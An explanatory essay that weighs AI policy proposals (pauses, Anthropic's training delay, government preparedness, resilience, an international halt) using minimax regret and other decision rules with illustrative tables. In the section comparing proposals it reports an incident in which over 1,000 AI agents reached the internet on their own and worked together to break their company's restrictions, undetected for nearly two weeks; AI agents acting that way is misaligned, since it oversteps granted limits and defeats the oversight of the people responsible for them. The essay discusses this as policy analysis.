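Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first if careful developers stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes: not building AI, which deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants companies and governments to slow it down.

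He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. A regret table can account for this by giving each way of building AI its own row.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and its alignment (how well the AI's behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

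This delay has few drawbacks, but it may not achieve much either. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At the start of Gan's scenario, a pause of that length would reduce a 75% risk of catastrophe by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, and estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

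Relying on these measures would cause the most regret if AI is dangerous and a long halt would have prevented extinction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone, because Chinese companies rely partly on American advances and would slow down too.

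Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Unlike an unconditional pause, this plan limits the regret if China refuses to cooperate.

### Preparing without restricting

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. They would recruit experts, set up secure testing, obtain information from companies and give regulators flexible legal powers. This takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late.

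The strategy calls for radical spending. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure even if it had only a 5% chance of helping, because AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. They worry much more about slowing innovation than about wasting money. They doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, since research would continue elsewhere and AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

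Their argument resembles the one about option value. But while people who wait to build AI can still build it later, those who wait to regulate it may be killed by it first. Waiting to regulate would therefore cause the most regret if AI became dangerous without a clear warning, or too quickly for even a well-prepared government to respond. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation would no longer be enough if serious dangers were already appearing.

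Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they instead recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help people defend important software against attack.

They describe many of these as "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. In decision theory, an option has no regret only if no other option would have been better in any state. An early warning system may be better than nothing in every scenario but much worse than a halt if AI is dangerous.

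Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend encouraging competition and releasing models that anyone can download. These measures would help if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. The regret from relying on resilience would be greatest if a superintelligent AI overcame every defence, because humanity cannot recover from extinction.

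In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They say society coped with computer worms through better software, testing and repairs, without restricting access to computers. They add that limits on AI would erode, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on those limits would be unprepared.

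They acknowledge that resilience requires many organisations to work together and that the US government is bad at organising this. Governments might therefore reject restrictions in favour of resilience and then fail to build it.

### Comparing the proposals

A table with invented values shows what the choice between these policies depends on. As before, AI's benefits are worth 10 and extinction is a loss of 100. A worldwide halt loses 4 by delaying the benefits and gives researchers time to make AI safe, while a permanent ban loses all 10. Building government capacity subtracts 0.5 and allows a halt in time if there is a warning. Resilience also subtracts 0.5 and reduces the probability of extinction from 100% to 90% if AI is dangerous and nobody stops it.

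| Policy | Value if safe | Value if dangerous, with warning | Value if dangerous, no warning | Largest regret | Largest regret if a halt is impossible before a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | −90 | 96 | 95.5 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Not available |
| Halt until safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Not available |
| Government capacity | 9.5 | 5.5 | −90.5 | 96.5 | 10 |
| Resilience | 9.5 | −80.5 | −80.5 | 86.5 | 86 |
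| Capacity and resilience | 9 | 5 | −81 | 87 | 1 |

The table omits Anthropic's delay, because its values would be almost the same as those for proceeding.

If every policy is available, minimax regret selects the halt, which also dominates the permanent ban. The halt would no longer dominate the ban if people might lift the halt by mistake, because a dangerous AI that seemed safe could then kill everyone.

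The choice between halting and preparing depends on whether danger could arrive without warning. If the column for that possibility were removed, capacity alone would have the smallest maximum regret, 0.5. Recent incidents provide evidence on both sides. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites one, made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The incident gave warning well short of catastrophe, but OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A faster or better hidden failure might not leave enough time to respond.

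*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. If governments will agree to a halt only after a warning, minimax regret selects capacity and resilience together. Neither policy helps much if danger arrives without warning, but no other policy on the shorter list would do much better in that case.

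The result also depends on whether a halt could make things worse. Suppose we add a state in which proceeding is safe but a halt lets a reckless rival build an AI that kills everyone. The halt is worth −94 in that state, and its largest regret is 104. If all the policies are available, the rule now selects resilience, whose largest regret is 86.5.

### Should governments restrict 90% of AI?

The economist Charles Manski found that minimax regret often recommends a mixture of options. If doctors don't know which of two treatments is better, they can give one to some patients and the other to the rest. Their largest possible regret is then smaller than if they gave everyone the same treatment, because some patients are sure to get the better treatment.

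Applied to the basic AI table, suppose governments restrict a fraction f of AI activity, and that benefits and harms are both proportional to the activity that remains. The regret is 10f if AI is safe and 90(1 − f) if it is dangerous. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10f = 90(1 − f), so f = 0.9.

Restricting 90% of activity therefore has a regret of 9 in both states, the same as the earlier lottery, but doesn't require governments to leave the decision to chance. For a benefit B and a loss L, maximum regret is lowest when the fraction restricted is 1 − B/L.

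This calculation makes sense for medicine because one patient's treatment doesn't usually harm other patients. If a tenth of patients receive a deadly drug, the other nine-tenths survive. But governments that restrict nine of ten AI projects will have saved nobody if the tenth kills everyone.

The next table compares three assumptions about ten equally beneficial projects: that the loss from a dangerous AI is proportional to the number of unrestricted projects, that a single project is enough to cause extinction, and that each project has an independent 5% chance of causing it.

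| Unrestricted projects | Largest regret if harm is proportional | Largest regret if one project is enough | Largest regret if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 98 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 97 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 30.1 |

If one project is enough to cause extinction, restricting nine out of ten is the worst policy in the table, because it gives up most of AI's benefits without removing any of the danger. A mixture can still make sense if each project adds only a little risk. Leaving one project unrestricted is better than restricting all ten if, in the state where AI is dangerous, that project's chance of causing extinction is below 11%.

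Governments could instead divide AI by kind of activity. The international agreement does this by halting the largest training projects while letting people use existing systems. Suppose existing AI provides 4 of the 10 units of benefit and cannot cause extinction. Halting only more advanced AI then has a largest regret of 6, which is lower than that of restricting 90% of all activity, even when harm is proportional.

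Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to doubt that compromise will work. Controlling a superintelligence would require a few institutions to hold power over AI, but they think protecting against ordinary misuse requires spreading that power more widely. Governments that tried to do some of each could weaken both protections.

### Testing policies in many scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, use a less strict method called robust decision making. They build a computer model to estimate how each policy would perform under different combinations of assumptions, of which there may be thousands, and calculate its regret in each. They then look for a policy whose regret is tolerable in most of these scenarios, even if it is not the best in any.

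Next, they look for conditions shared by the scenarios in which that policy fails. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding a plan to change course if certain warning signs appear, and test it again.

In the table of proposals, capacity building has little regret if AI is safe or if there is a warning, but it fails when danger comes without warning. An analyst using RAND's method would see this and look for ways to detect danger earlier. One possibility is Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators with the same access as employees inside AI companies.

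This is a practical way to improve a policy, but low regret in most scenarios is a weak standard when the remaining scenarios involve extinction. A policy could do well in 95 scenarios out of 100 and lead to human extinction in the other five. The combined probability of those five need not be 5%, because analysts can add as many versions of a safe future as they like.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), takes a simpler approach, using four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but accidents, misuse and social disruption cancel out different amounts of them. Jackson argues that countries that manage such harms well could eventually overtake countries that developed advanced AI first, so resilience is a hedge against uncertainty about how harmful AI will be. But he deliberately chose scenarios between extraordinary abundance and cataclysm, so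 they support resilience against recoverable harms without testing whether it would be enough to prevent extinction.

### How much depends on the choice of rule?

Some of these recommendations don't require minimax regret. With the values in the table of proposals, the main rules select these policies:

| Rule | If a halt is possible now | If a halt is impossible before a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt until safe | Resilience |
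| Minimax regret | Halt until safe | Capacity and resilience |
| Expected value: 4% chance of danger with warning, 1% without | Government capacity | Government capacity |
| Expected value: 10% chance of danger with warning, 10% without | Halt until safe | Capacity and resilience |

Building government capacity has a fairly strong case under expected value, because it is better than proceeding without preparation if the chance of danger with a warning is above about 0.5%. Maximin does not support it when a halt is impossible before a warning, because the worst case is then danger without warning, where the spending achieves nothing.

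The case for an immediate halt needs stronger assumptions. Under expected value, a halt is better than building capacity only if the chance of danger without warning is above roughly 3%. Minimax regret and maximin both select the halt without an estimate of that chance, as long as the table includes danger without warning as a possible state and a halt is possible and would work.

Only minimax regret recommends restricting exactly 90% of AI activity when harm is proportional. Maximin recommends restricting all of it. Maximising expected value means restricting all or none, unless AI has exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case every fraction is equally good.
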